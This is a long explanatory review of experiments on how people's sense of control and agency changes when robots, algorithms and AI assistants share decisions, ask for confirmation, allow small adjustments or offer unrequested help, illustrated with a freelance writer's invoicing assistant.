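With a physical robot, even moderate help can reduce the feeling of control. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people steer a robot arm towards an object with a joystick. The system blended their command with its own:

movement = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

The person steered alone at α = 0, and the robot set the direction at α = 1, though the arm moved only while the person was using the joystick. People rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm". As α rose, their ratings fell and the arm took shorter, more efficient paths.

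The joystick players in the tracking game felt no such loss at moderate levels of help. One difference is that the arm's users knew about the blending and could see the arm move in a direction they hadn't chosen, whereas the computer in the tracking game mostly hid players' errors from them. Collier and colleagues measured the angle between the person's command and the arm's movement, and larger angles went with lower ratings.

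Participants then got a dial to set α, the level of assistance, themselves. In 54% of 192 trials, the average setting was at or near the halfway point. The dial started there, which may have influenced their choice, and in two-thirds of trials people kept the same setting throughout the task. They chose settings near full assistance in 20% of trials and no assistance in 5%, so people may still want help even when they feel less in control with it.

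*Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of running a household robot. The 21 participants read descriptions of the robots and rated how much agency they would feel with each on a five-point scale. The user operated the first robot entirely by remote control. The second learned chores from the user's demonstrations and then worked alone. The third worked alone as its manufacturer had programmed it. A professional the user didn't know operated the fourth remotely.

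A statistical model fitted to the answers estimated people's expected sense of agency at 3.4 for a robot they controlled, 2.5 for one they had programmed and 1.5 for a fully autonomous one. The estimate for a robot run by a stranger was about 1.4, or 2.6 if the user trusted the operator. Involving a third party therefore reduced people's expected sense of agency more than letting the robot act alone did.

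Yang and colleagues conclude that programming a robot oneself "highly preserved" the sense of agency. That is generous, since 2.5 is below the middle of the scale and only about halfway between the scores for the fully autonomous and remote-controlled robots. In the descriptions, users could also take over the robot they had programmed if they disliked its actions, while the fully autonomous robot could start chores nobody had requested. The extra point could therefore come from setting the rules, being able to step in or keeping the initiative.

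Which robot people preferred depended on the chore. For watering plants or fetching the mail, most people wanted one of the two robots that worked alone. For playing a board game with an ill mother or feeding the dog, the remote-controlled robot was the most common first choice, and some people preferred a human stranger to any robot acting alone. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medication, people overwhelmingly wanted to control the robot themselves. Some participants also said that just deciding to buy and use a robot would make them feel responsible for what it did.

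All 21 participants were under 35, and 18 were women. None of them used the robots, so they were predicting how they would feel. People who had to demonstrate every chore might enjoy it less than they expected.

### A partner that could step in

An assistant may affect how people feel about their own actions just by being able to act. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) tested this in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, using a game in which a circle grew until someone stopped it. Players lost fewer points the longer they waited, but lost the most if the circle turned red. They played sometimes alone and sometimes with "Bobby", a program with a smiling avatar, which stopped the circle in 30% of trials and only when it was nearly full size.

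The comparison included only trials in which the player had pressed the key, so the action and its result were the same with or without Bobby. Among the 123 people in the first analysis, ratings of control averaged 69 out of 100 when they played alone and 63 with Bobby. In a second experiment, with 102 people, the averages were 72 and 62. When Bobby only watched and couldn't act, people felt about as much control as they did alone, so it was Bobby's power to act that lowered the ratings.

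Binding changed in the opposite direction. In the first experiment, people judged the gap between their key press and its effect to be 98% of its true length when alone and 91% with Bobby. The second experiment showed a similar but smaller change, and the statistical evidence was fairly weak in both. Le and colleagues suggest that stepping in was more of a choice with Bobby because players could have left the job to it. They accept that binding is a disputed measure but think it is useful for comparing closely matched conditions. In their account, ratings reflect how people assign responsibility, while binding reflects how strongly they connect an action with its effect.

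The ratings are the more relevant result for someone who uses an AI agent. If they carry over to AI agents, giving an agent permission to send invoices could make the writer feel slightly less in control even of the invoices he sends without it. The ratings fell by only 5 to 10 points out of 100, in a game where little was at stake.

### A travel assistant with and without confirmation

*Balancing automation and control* (Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test. In a role-play, employed adults in Germany used a chatbot to file a travel request for a business trip from Hamburg to Munich. One version filed the request as soon as it had the details. The other showed the user the details first and filed the request only after they confirmed. Each person used one version and then rated it on trust, perceived autonomy, transparency, ease of use and usefulness. The abstract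 gives 451 participants, but the analysis covers 462, with 233 using the automatic version and 229 using the version that asked for confirmation.

The researchers first compared the two groups on all five ratings together and found a small difference. The version people used accounted for about 2.4% of the variation in the combination of ratings that best separated the groups (Pillai's trace = 0.024). The p-value was 0.047, so a difference at least this large would appear in about 1 in 21 such experiments if confirmation had no effect.

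Hennekeuser and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two versions on any individual rating. After correction for the number of tests, the p-value was 1.000 for perceived autonomy and 0.213 for transparency, the lowest of any rating. Differences by age and gender were clearer. Younger people found both versions more transparent and more useful, and men found them more useful than women did.

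Hennekeuser and colleagues argue that a second statistical test supports the combined effect. But that test put confirmation, age and gender into one model, and together they explained 3.5% of the variation. Age and gender alone could have produced that result. The safest conclusion is that asking for confirmation had a very small effect or none. A combined result like this also doesn't show which version people liked better.

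Part of the reason may be that the confirmation step changed little. In both versions the user started the request, gave the destination and date, and got the trip they asked for. The questions about perceived autonomy included whether people could decide how to complete the task, and a final yes or no hardly affects that. The trip was also imaginary, so a wrong date would have harmed nobody. The researchers didn't plant mistakes to see whether people caught them, so the experiment can't show whether confirmation gave users more actual control.

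Study design may also matter. Ueda, Collier, Yang, Le and their colleagues all had each participant rate several conditions, and Wen and colleagues expect people to exaggerate differences in that situation. The chatbot's users saw only one version, so they had nothing to compare it with. That is closer to ordinary life, where people seldom try the same assistant with and without a confirmation box, but it also makes a modest real difference harder to detect.

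The paper recommends automatic action for routine, low-risk tasks and confirmation for high-stakes ones. That may be sensible, but the experiment used only one task and didn't vary the stakes.

### Choosing and confirming

The autopilot and travel assistant findings seem to conflict, but the two systems took different choices away from people. The autopilot chose the heading at every level above complete control. The automatic travel assistant let the user choose the trip and removed only the last click. People may care more about what they get to choose than about whether they give the final approval.

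Pagliari and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people had the strongest sense of agency when they could choose among the most options, and the weakest when there was only one. An approval request usually presents a single finished proposal. Limerick and colleagues cite work by Kumar and Srinivasan suggesting that when people control the goal, controlling the detailed movements does not affect their sense of agency. People likewise expected to feel more agency over a household robot that followed their own program than over one that followed the manufacturer's.

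Delegating may still reduce the feeling of control somewhat. Pagliari and colleagues report a study in which people felt less agency when they ordered someone else to act than when they acted themselves. The orders were coercive, so the result may not apply to asking a chatbot to book a train. But it is a reason to doubt that giving an AI a well-written standing rule would feel the same as doing the job oneself.

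None of these experiments compared standing rules with confirmation requests in a working AI assistant. Most lasted minutes or hours and showed people the result of each action almost at once. But an assistant may act overnight, and its user may not discover a mistake until a client complains a week later. People might value a confirmation step far more than Anna Schneider's stand-ins did if real money were at stake, or they might barely notice it after hundreds of routine requests.

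The evidence favours giving the writer a say earlier in his assistant's work. He could decide which clients it may bill, how soon it should remind them to pay and whether it should mention late payment, or he could choose between two drafts. Another "confirm" button probably wouldn't make him feel much more in control, though it might still be worth having if it helps him notice a wrong amount.

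## What will people give up to keep the decision?

People can rate control highly without giving anything up for it. The freelance writer could tell a researcher that he likes to be consulted and still be unwilling to give up any money for it. Economists and psychologists have therefore run experiments in which keeping a decision can lower people's pay. Many people keep it anyway, but how much they will sacrifice depends on what they are deciding. Some would rather hand a hard choice to a machine.

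### Putting a price on deciding

People may keep a decision for practical reasons. They may expect to choose better than anyone else would, or suspect that another person would act out of self-interest. An experiment has to rule out these reasons before it can show that people value deciding for its own sake.

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) used two steps to measure what people would give up to keep a decision. In the first, one of two players had the right to choose a project and how much effort to put into it. More effort raised the chance of success but cost money for whoever made it. She could pass the right to her partner, who earned more from a different project, and she named the lowest effort she would accept from the partner in return. At that level, she found keeping the decision and passing it on equally attractive.

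Each of those options was also a gamble with known odds and payouts. In the second step, the same player put a cash value on each gamble, with nothing to decide. If she had cared only about the payouts, the two values would have matched. On average, people valued the gamble from handing over the decision about 17% more than the gamble from keeping it.

Suppose a player thinks the gamble she would keep is worth $10. At a 17% premium, she gives up the decision only for a gamble worth at least $11.70, so deciding is worth $1.70 to her. Dislike of risk can't explain the gap, because it affects her valuations in the second step too. A belief that she is the better judge can't explain it either, because she knows the odds of both gambles.

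In the invoice example, 17% of a 10-point gain is 1.7 points, which almost cancels the 2 points lost to an interruption. This is only a rough guide, because the percentage comes from a laboratory game with a partner who had different interests, whereas the writer's assistant should share his interests. The percentage is also an average, and people differ. Freundt, Herz and Kopp found in *Choosing (not) to choose* that a majority valued making a choice even when it brought them no other benefit, while a substantial minority were averse to it.

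### A forecast that people could adjust

People may be satisfied with keeping only part of the decision. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people in a laboratory to predict how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. More accurate forecasts earned a larger bonus, up to $5. Participants could use a statistical model, and the researchers told them it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

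Before they started, most participants had to choose between using their own forecasts and using the model's. Participants differed in how far they were allowed to change the model's forecasts if they chose it. A second experiment, with 816 people online, tested smaller adjustments.

| Experiment | What people could change | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Nothing | 32% |
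| Laboratory | 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% |
| Laboratory | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Online | Nothing | 47% |
| Online | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Online | Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Online | Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

Letting people move a forecast by up to two percentiles raised use of the model by 21 percentage points. Widening the limit from two to ten raised it by only three more points, which could easily be chance. On average, people adjusted the forecasts by less than they were allowed, moving them 1.33 percentiles when the limit was two and 5 when it was ten. In both experiments, people who could make adjustments forecast more accurately and earned more, because more of them used the model.

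A third experiment tested whether this acceptance lasts once people have used the model and seen their errors. Dietvorst and colleagues assigned 818 people to a method for ten forecasts, told them how they had done, and let them choose a method for ten more. People who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process than those who had to accept its forecasts. In the second round, 30% of the people who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. Part of that difference may arise because the people who couldn't adjust the model made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they never saw how inaccurate they were at forecasting.

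The supplement to the paper repeats the main result with a different forecasting task. The all-or-nothing choice may still exaggerate how reluctant people are. In *Not So Averse After All*, Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz replaced the traditional test of algorithm aversion, which asks people to abandon their own forecasts. The laboratory experiment gives some support to the concern that the all-or-nothing choice exaggerates reluctance. One group saw each of the model's forecasts and could use it as much or as little as they liked. They still relied on the model a good deal, giving answers about 8 percentiles from its forecasts on average, compared with about 19 for people who did not see them.

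### Reluctance to use AI or reluctance to let go

People don't seem to keep decisions because they distrust machines, since they were even less willing to rely on another person. Dietvorst and colleagues offered about 2,000 people forecasts from either the model or an earlier participant. Both sources missed by 17.5 percentiles on average, and participants knew it. When people couldn't change the forecasts, 46% chose the model's and 21% chose the person's. When they could move each forecast by up to five percentiles, the shares rose by similar amounts, to 69% and 41%.

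Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, found a similar result in two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Participants had money at stake in the decisions, and the experiments measured each person's willingness to delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew the agents performed better. They were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human.

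Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that apparent aversion to algorithms may come more from a general preference for making one's own decisions than from distrust of AI. Consistent with this, an older study by Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people generally favoured an algorithm's advice over another person's, but less so when the algorithm's estimate would replace their own.

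None of this evidence measures the value of authority as cleanly as the two-step game did. A manager who hears that an agent hires better than she does may keep the decision because she is overconfident and believes she will beat it this time. Overconfidence can also lead people to keep decisions from other people. If people hold back because they value authority or because they are overconfident, a company that publishes better accuracy figures for its assistant will win over only some of them.

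### A final say against a better result

Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, tested how people trade off control against better results. In the first of three experiments, 211 people in the UK imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income and chose between an algorithm and a human expert. Each option promised a return of either 3% or 21%. Each also gave the person either less control, by investing the money automatically, or more, by recommending an investment and waiting for permission.

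People rated their preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). Promising a higher return from the algorithm moved the average rating 2.4 points towards the algorithm, while giving people the final say over the algorithm's decision moved the rating by only half a point.

In the second experiment, 210 people had a real £1 to invest. Anyone who picked an option with a final say then saw one button to buy and another to abort. The promised return still had a large effect on people's choices, even though the better return was worth only an extra 18 pence. Having the final say had no reliable effect. But people may not care much about a veto over £1, and an experiment of this size could have missed a small effect.

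Dating produced a different answer. Another 210 people imagined that an algorithm or a human expert would choose someone for them to go out with, with a match accuracy of either 75% or 95%. Here the final say moved preferences for the algorithm by 1.7 points and the higher accuracy by 1.3. When only the algorithm offered a final say, the average was 5.55, well on the algorithm's side of the scale. When only the human offered it, the average was 2.22. (The three samples come to 631 people, although the abstract gives a total of 841.)

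Schaap and colleagues think control may matter more in dating than in investing because a good result is harder to define and a bad choice may threaten a person's sense of identity. A simpler explanation is that people know things about their own taste that a matchmaker doesn't, so a veto lets them avoid a bad date. Most small investors have no such knowledge about a stock. If so, people wanted the final say in dating because it could get them a better date, not for its own sake. The dating experiment was also hypothetical, and in investing the modest effect of control disappeared once real money was involved.

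This suggests that the writer's final say is worth most on matters he knows better than his assistant does. He may know that an editor is on leave after a death in the family and shouldn't get a payment reminder this week, but he probably has no view on which of two payment processors is quicker.

### When people would rather not decide

Deciding can also be a burden. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, with 5,639 participants in total, on a choice between two charitable donations. One option was $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child, and the other was $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Both reduce young children's risk of death. When the choice was real, the researchers paid out the donation for one in ten participants.

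Before choosing a charity, participants could delegate the decision, some to another participant and others to an AI they knew almost nothing about. Those who delegated never found out which charity got the money. In the first experiment, mostly with students, 17% of those offered an AI delegated, compared with 6.75% of those offered a human. In the second, with broader samples in Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%.

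Some of the Karlsruhe participants evidently wanted to be rid of the decision. In the second experiment, 41% of those who found the choice very difficult delegated it, compared with 17% of those who found it very easy. Earlier research had generally found that people don't want machines to make moral decisions, but many of those studies asked about hypothetical dilemmas, whereas the Karlsruhe participants had a decision of their own to make.

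People who delegated also rated their own responsibility about 0.8 points lower on a five-point scale than people who decided for themselves, and the gap was wider when the delegate was an AI. People who felt little responsibility to begin with may have been more likely to delegate, so the gap doesn't prove that delegating made people feel less responsible.

The second experiment allows a more informative comparison because participants were randomly assigned to face either a real or a hypothetical donation. Delegation to the AI was higher when the donation was real (29.7%) than when it was hypothetical (25.9%), while delegation to a human was lower (15.9%, compared with 20.7%). People who could delegate to the AI also rated its ability to make such decisions slightly higher when the donation was real (2.81 out of 5, compared with 2.63). Hüholt and Szech argue that people convinced themselves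 the AI was better at these decisions in order to justify handing them over.

The change in opinion was small, and people's explanations for delegating support more than one interpretation. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI wrote that it would make a better decision, and 19% wrote that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, only 4% mentioned a better decision and 44% mentioned responsibility. Some people may have chosen the AI simply because they believed it would decide well, though it was a neural network trained to imitate the participants who decided for themselves.

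Even with the AI available, more than 70% of people in each experiment kept the decision. The Karlsruhe results are therefore consistent with the finding that most people value deciding, but they suggest that some people would pay to avoid it when a choice is hard and somebody else bears the consequences. A user whose assistant asks which of two struggling suppliers to pay first may prefer not to choose. If the assistant chooses for him, he may feel less responsible for the supplier who has to wait, although it is his money and his debt.

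### A small choice that counts

Most people in the forecasting experiments were content with a very limited say in the forecast, and giving them that say did little harm to accuracy. People in the third experiment who chose their own forecasts missed by 24.5 percentiles on average, against about 17.5 for the model. If 47% of people use the model, as in the online experiment, the average error is about 21.2. If letting people adjust the model's forecasts by up to two percentiles raises that share to 68% and leaves the model's accuracy unchanged, the average falls to 19.7. Even if everyone using the model moved every forecast two percentiles in the wrong direction, the average would be 21.1, no worse than without the adjustment.

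The writer's assistant could similarly let him move a payment reminder by a day or two, or choose between a friendly draft and a firm one. The travel assistant's confirmation step only let people accept or refuse a finished request, and it did not reliably change their perceived autonomy. Adjusting may satisfy people more than confirming does, but this is only a reasonable guess because the two results come from different tasks and measures.

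Tight limits on adjustments also make sense only when the system is better at the task than the person. The forecasting model was better, and people who stayed close to it did better too. Dietvorst and colleagues note that larger adjustments may improve accuracy when people have important information that the algorithm lacks. If a designer lets the writer move a reminder by only two days, the writer must also be able to cancel it to protect the grieving editor.

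Some users will want more control than a small adjustment gives them. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 American adults covering 45 possible uses of AI agents, found that people often wanted the agent to do much of the work while a human kept some involvement, oversight or the final say. People who worried that automating a task would make it less fulfilling wanted less automation. For someone who enjoys writing to clients, for example, choosing between two drafts probably won't make up for no longer writing them.

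If a two-percentile adjustment wins almost as many users as a ten-percentile one, a company might try a slider that changes nothing. It might work just as well until somebody noticed, but it would be manipulation, because people would accept the system on the false belief that they had a say in the result. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez offer guidance for building AI systems that enhance people's agency instead of diminishing it, and a fake slider fails that standard.

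In the forecasting experiments, by contrast, people's adjustments did count towards their pay. Before choosing, they had to type out a sentence stating how much they could change, so they knew exactly how narrow a limit they were accepting. A designer can test any small choice the same way by asking whether users would still be content if they knew exactly what it affected.

A choice with a real effect can fail that test too. Suppose the assistant lets the writer pick the colour of his invoices but decides by itself when to threaten a client with legal action. The colour changes as he asked, but he may think he also controls how the assistant treats his clients. The assistant should tell him that it decides when to threaten them, and he may then want that decision back.

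## When does help that nobody asked for put people off?

An assistant can leave every decision to the freelance writer and still put him off by offering help unprompted. Suppose a message pops up while he is drafting an article and offers to improve his opening paragraph. He can decline in a second, but he has already lost his train of thought, and he may take the offer as a sign that the paragraph is poor. Research on colleagues found that unrequested help can make the recipient feel less competent. Researchers have since tested whether help from AI has the same effect, using both imagined scenarios and working software.

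### An unexpected message at work

Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, ran two online experiments with full-time US workers. In the first, 761 people imagined preparing a presentation for a client. Some read that they had asked for help, and others that a message had popped up offering it. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor.

Participants then rated self-threat, the feeling that something harms their good opinion of themselves, by responding to statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence". They also rated how willing they would be to accept the help and how likely to use it in future.

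The second experiment, with 571 people, used a fictional PowerPoint add-on called PPointAI. In one version, the person asked it for help. In another, it offered to work on some ideas and asked whether to proceed. In the third, it said it had already used the person's data to draft a presentation, which it attached.

| Helper | How the help arrived | Self-threat | Willingness to accept | Likelihood of future use |
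|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | Requested | 1.83 | 6.24 | 80 |
| Colleague | Unrequested | 2.83 | 5.46 | 73 |
| ChatGPT | Requested | 2.37 | 5.43 | 66 |
| ChatGPT | Unrequested | 2.70 | 4.91 | 57 |
| PPointAI | Requested | 2.47 | 5.38 | 59 |
| PPointAI | Offered | 2.93 | 4.88 | 52 |
| PPointAI | Delivered without asking | 2.84 | 5.08 | 56 |

When ChatGPT offered help that people hadn't asked for, self-threat rose by 0.33 and willingness to accept the help fell by 0.52. These changes are modest, at about a quarter and a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers varied).

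Compared with requested help, unrequested help from Taylor, a colleague, raised self-threat by a full point, three times the increase for ChatGPT. This was mostly because people were so comfortable asking a colleague. Harari and Amir suggest that asking colleagues is easier because colleagues expect to return each other's favours, an expectation people don't extend to software. When the help was unrequested, self-threat did not differ reliably between Taylor and ChatGPT. People were also about as willing to accept unrequested help from Taylor as requested help from ChatGPT.

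People found PPointAI's offer no less threatening than its finished draft. The small difference between them could easily be due to chance, and the offer did slightly worse on every measure in the table. Harari and Amir conclude that adding a confirmation step may not be enough to make uninvited help welcome.

The add-on hadn't sent its draft to the client or replaced anyone's slides, so the person still decided whether to use it. The experiment is therefore evidence about an assistant that prepares an invoice without being asked, not about how the writer would react if the assistant sent one. The offer also asked people to upload their data, while the draft arrived complete.

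Self-threat also explains only part of people's reluctance. In the second experiment, each extra point of self-threat went with a drop of 0.47 in willingness to accept help. The offer raised self-threat by 0.46, which would account for about 0.22 of the 0.50 drop in willingness. Some of the rest may have little to do with the AI's initiative, because a person who asks for help in a story presumably wants it, while someone who gets a pop-up may have been managing without help.

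### Help with work that people take pride in

Unrequested help seems to bother people most when it concerns something they are supposed to be good at. Adam, Diebel and Goutier (2023), in *The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents*, tested this with 199 software developers. The developers found help more threatening when the AI started it than when they started it themselves, but only when the AI was more competent than they were. This is awkward for companies that build assistants, because an offer is most useful when the assistant is better at the task than the user.

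People's reactions to unrequested help also depend on the task. In an experiment with 135 people, Goutier, Diebel and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks*, found that unrequested help raised self-threat more when the task was important to the person's identity. The writer might be glad of an offer to chase a late payment, since bookkeeping is unlikely to be central to his identity, but an offer to rewrite his opening paragraph is more likely to put him off.

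Diebel, Goutier and colleagues (2024) looked at self-esteem directly in *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive*. They asked 92 people to imagine writing code for a new feature and realising that it was taking longer than usual. In one version, the person asked an AI tool called CoCreator to take over. In the other, CoCreator pointed out that they were being slow and offered to take over. In both versions, the person had to type "YES" before the tool could start.

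People who were offered help without asking for it reported a greater loss of confidence in their own competence than people who had asked, averaging 4.21 versus 3.45 on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with the tool, averaging 3.14 versus 4.23 on a seven-point scale. The evidence for the difference in satisfaction is much stronger. In a simple comparison of averages, a gap in confidence this large would appear about 7% of the time even if the offer had no effect. That figure falls below the usual 5% threshold only after adjusting for age, gender and other characteristics.

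Damaged self-esteem again seems to explain only a small part of the effect. The unrequested offer lowered people's intention to use CoCreator by 1.64 points, and by 1.41 points after the researchers accounted for the loss of self-esteem. A difference in the wording of the scenarios may explain more of the drop. People who asked for help told CoCreator that they wouldn't review its code, while those who got the offer were told by CoCreator that they wouldn't be able to. The latter group may have disliked being shut out of their own project more than they disliked the offer.

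In Diebel and colleagues' study, the unrequested offer of help hurt people's confidence more if they rated themselves as knowledgeable about AI. Harari and Amir describe this as a finding about how much the AI knows, but the questionnaire asked about the user's knowledge. The result is therefore compatible with the finding about highly competent AI but doesn't confirm it.

*The New Social Image* reports that workplace AI with low competence or low proactivity generally improved people's feelings of ownership, meaning and satisfaction in their jobs. But *When AI Takes the Lead* (Zhu, Lu and Zhang, 2026) found that people were more willing overall to engage with an AI when it started the collaboration. They felt a loss of status but also saw the AI as more accountable. One reason for their willingness may be that this AI invited people to work with it, whereas CoCreator offered to take the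 work away.

### What an imagined offer leaves out

These experiments may understate how irritating an interruption is, because participants only read about a pop-up and didn't lose their place in a difficult paragraph when one appeared. They may also overstate how much people would dislike the help, because participants never saw whether it was any good. A draft that saves two hours might make up for slightly hurting someone's pride. Each participant read about only one message, so nobody had time to get used to the assistant or tire of it.

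Intentions can also differ from behaviour. In the Karlsruhe donation experiments, people were more willing to delegate a choice to an AI when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical. Harari and Amir acknowledge that they measured only what people said they would do, and that American office workers preparing a presentation may not represent other people or tasks. The scenarios are better evidence that an uninvited offer can feel like criticism than of how often people would refuse one.

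### Choosing the moment

For evidence on real offers, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, added unrequested suggestions to a code editor made by the software company JetBrains. Fifteen professional developers completed the study, which covered five days of their normal work. The assistant offered to improve their code at three moments:

| When the offer appeared | Offers | Opened | Dismissed |
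|---|---|---|---|
| After the developer committed a change, saving a finished piece of work to the project's history | 155 | 52% | Not given |
| After the developer gave the AI an unclear instruction | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer rejected an edit by the AI | 39 | 31% | 62% |

One developer said that after committing a change he was still thinking about whether his code was good, so a review fitted what he was doing. Another said the offers that followed a rejected edit felt "like advertisement". These rates were stable over the five days, although the number of active users fell from 18 to 8.

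The offers differed in content as well as timing. After a commit, the assistant offered to review finished work, which many developers want anyway, while after a rejection it offered more help to someone who had just turned its help down. The offers came from only 18 computers, so a few keen users could have had a large influence on the results. Opening a suggestion also doesn't mean it was useful, and only 27% of participants rated the assistant's suggestions as reliable.

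*Assistance or Disruption?* describes a more closely controlled test, in which 18 computer science students each completed three programming tasks. For one task they used an assistant that responded only to requests, and for the others, two assistants that could offer help or edit the code without being asked. These assistants did so 398 times. The students used the help 53% of the time and ignored it 35% of the time. The other 12% were disruptions, in which a student stopped to look, found the help useless and dismissed or undid it.

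Students responded best to help that came after they had pasted in several lines of code (73% made use of the help), written a comment (69%) or run the program (67%). Running a program is a natural pause, and it also gives the assistant something specific to discuss, such as an error message. Finishing a block of code is also a natural pause, but the assistant often just acknowledged the code and asked whether students needed anything else. Students ignored about half of these messages.

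The 69% overstates how reliable comments were as a cue. The assistant treated comments as possible requests, but one student wrote them as personal notes and found the responses distracting. It also treated selecting code as a cue, although some students did this only to help them concentrate. Clippy made a similar mistake when it treated the word "Dear" as a cue to offer help.

Silence was the hardest cue to interpret. The assistant offered help after a student had done nothing for 30 seconds, on the assumption that the student was free or stuck. But many students were thinking, and preferred to try the problem themselves before asking for help. The assistant waited 30 seconds longer each time a student ignored one of these offers, which made it less annoying but no better at telling whether a student was thinking or stuck.

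A system can also look for signs that someone is too busy to interrupt. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* describes a system that withholds suggestions when a programmer is typing fast, making frequent corrections or running into many errors. But errors don't reliably show that a programmer wants to be left alone. The students in *Assistance or Disruption?* reported few disruptions while debugging, and several wanted help as soon as a test failed, though others feared that the assistant would add new errors.

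### Does it save time?

Programmers dealt with unrequested help faster than with help they had requested. The students took about 19 seconds to interpret each response from the assistants that took the initiative, compared with 34.5 seconds for the one that waited to be asked. The JetBrains developers averaged 45 seconds for unrequested help and 101 seconds for requested help. Kuo and colleagues suggest that a well-timed suggestion is easier to absorb because it concerns what the developer is already doing. Requested help may also take longer because people ask about harder problems. The JetBrains figures cover only suggestions that developers accepted or copied, so they leave out time spent on bad ones.

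Saving seconds on each response didn't help the students finish sooner. They averaged just under 17 minutes per task, with no reliable difference between the three assistants. On a seven-point scale of disruption, they rated the two assistants that took the initiative 4.61 and 3.78, compared with 1.56 for the one that waited. The assistant rated 3.78 showed where the AI was working and what it was about to do, but its improvement over the other could be chance. The researchers counted only about one intervention in eight as a disruption, but those seem to have been enough to affect how the students felt about the whole session.

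Professional developers were more positive. Two-thirds of those in the JetBrains study thought the suggestions helped them finish tasks faster, but Kuo and colleagues didn't measure whether the suggestions saved time.

### Ideas or sentences

Two suggestions that arrive at the same moment can leave a person feeling very differently about the result. In *Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity?*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 people. Fifteen outlined stories, and the other 15 secretly played the AI. These operators could see the writer's face and screen and hear them think aloud. They decided when to make a suggestion and usually picked one that a language model had drafted.

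Each writer worked for 45 minutes with each of two kinds of suggestion. One was a next sentence, which the writer could add to the story with a click. The other was an idea or question about the plot, which the writer could "like" but not paste in. Writers didn't ask for either kind, and a session included about 16 suggestions on average.

Writers felt more autonomy and ownership when the AI gave them ideas than when it gave them ready-made sentences, and more of them thought their writing skills had improved. They also found working from ideas more mentally demanding and felt more rushed. The AI contributed more to the story when it supplied sentences. Across all the sessions, writers reported less autonomy the more the AI seemed to have contributed. Those who accepted more suggestions also felt less autonomous.

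Some writers reported both a large contribution from the AI and a strong sense of autonomy. To explain them, Yin and colleagues divided a measure of how much new material entered the story by a measure of how closely the text resembled the AI's suggestions:

AI-augmented inspiration = creativity gain ÷ AI contribution

A high score means the writer produced a lot of new material and copied little. Writers with high scores tended to have autonomy while also feeling that the AI contributed a lot. One said that the core creative direction was still their own even when the AI had completed some of the text. But "creativity gain" measures how much the words in each new passage differ from the words already in the story, so a sudden and pointless change of subject would count as creative.

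The suggestions may have helped people who were stuck. After a suggestion, writers typed about 1.2 times as fast as their average for the session, and 8 of the 15 said the AI was especially helpful when they were blocked. However, the operators often waited for a frown or a long pause before making a suggestion, so some writers would have sped up again anyway. The number is unknown because there was no comparison group that worked without suggestions.

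Even help that suited the story could come too late. One writer complained that most of the plot ideas were twists for passages the writer had already finished. Others found the suggestions too frequent. Some operators noticed when a writer kept rejecting suggestions and made fewer of them, a simple adjustment that software could copy.

The freelance writer could get the same choice. While he is drafting, the assistant might ask whether readers will know who the minister is, instead of rewriting the sentence that mentions her. He would do more of the work, but the article would feel more like his own. For a payment reminder, where he doesn't care about being the author, a finished draft is probably better.

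### Letting the user set the terms

People disagree about how forward an assistant should be, so no default will suit everyone. One JetBrains developer wanted a review after every commit, while another complained that the assistant's offers were "not always necessary" and annoying to dismiss. In early trials of the assistant, seven developers found it intrusive when the chat window opened by itself and preferred a small notice that let them choose whether to open it. This is some evidence from a real product that asking first can help, at least when the alternative takes over part of the screen. But one participant in the later study wanted the assistant to go straight to the chat without asking.

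Luo and colleagues compared a help button with an idle timer in sliding-block puzzles, with a third group that had no AI. People with the timer also chose how many moves the AI would make each time. The timer was a simple standing rule, so the help arrived unprompted but on terms the person had set.

People rated the AI's helpfulness at 5.0 out of 7 with the timer and 4.1 with the button. With only 22 people in each group, this gap could be chance. It became statistically reliable only after the researchers adjusted for how much help people had used or how far they had got. Neither form of help improved overall progress. The help did cut out wasted moves, but people with no AI finished with more money than those with the timer, who had to pay for the AI's moves.

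Many of the programming students didn't tolerate help that came after a pause. The puzzle players may have tolerated it because they had chosen the length of the pause. But the tasks were also very different, since puzzle players lost money by pausing, while students who stopped to think about a program had less reason to hurry. How people like to work also matters. Among the puzzle players without AI, 10 of the 12 who planned their moves said they would rather ask for help, while 5 of the 9 who worked by trial and error wanted help to appear after failed attempts.

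The freelance writer could tell the assistant to look for unpaid work every Friday afternoon and never to comment on an article he is still drafting. The assistant could then find his forgotten invoice, which neither a button nor an idle timer would do. The reminder would come at a time he chose and on a subject where he is unlikely to feel judged.

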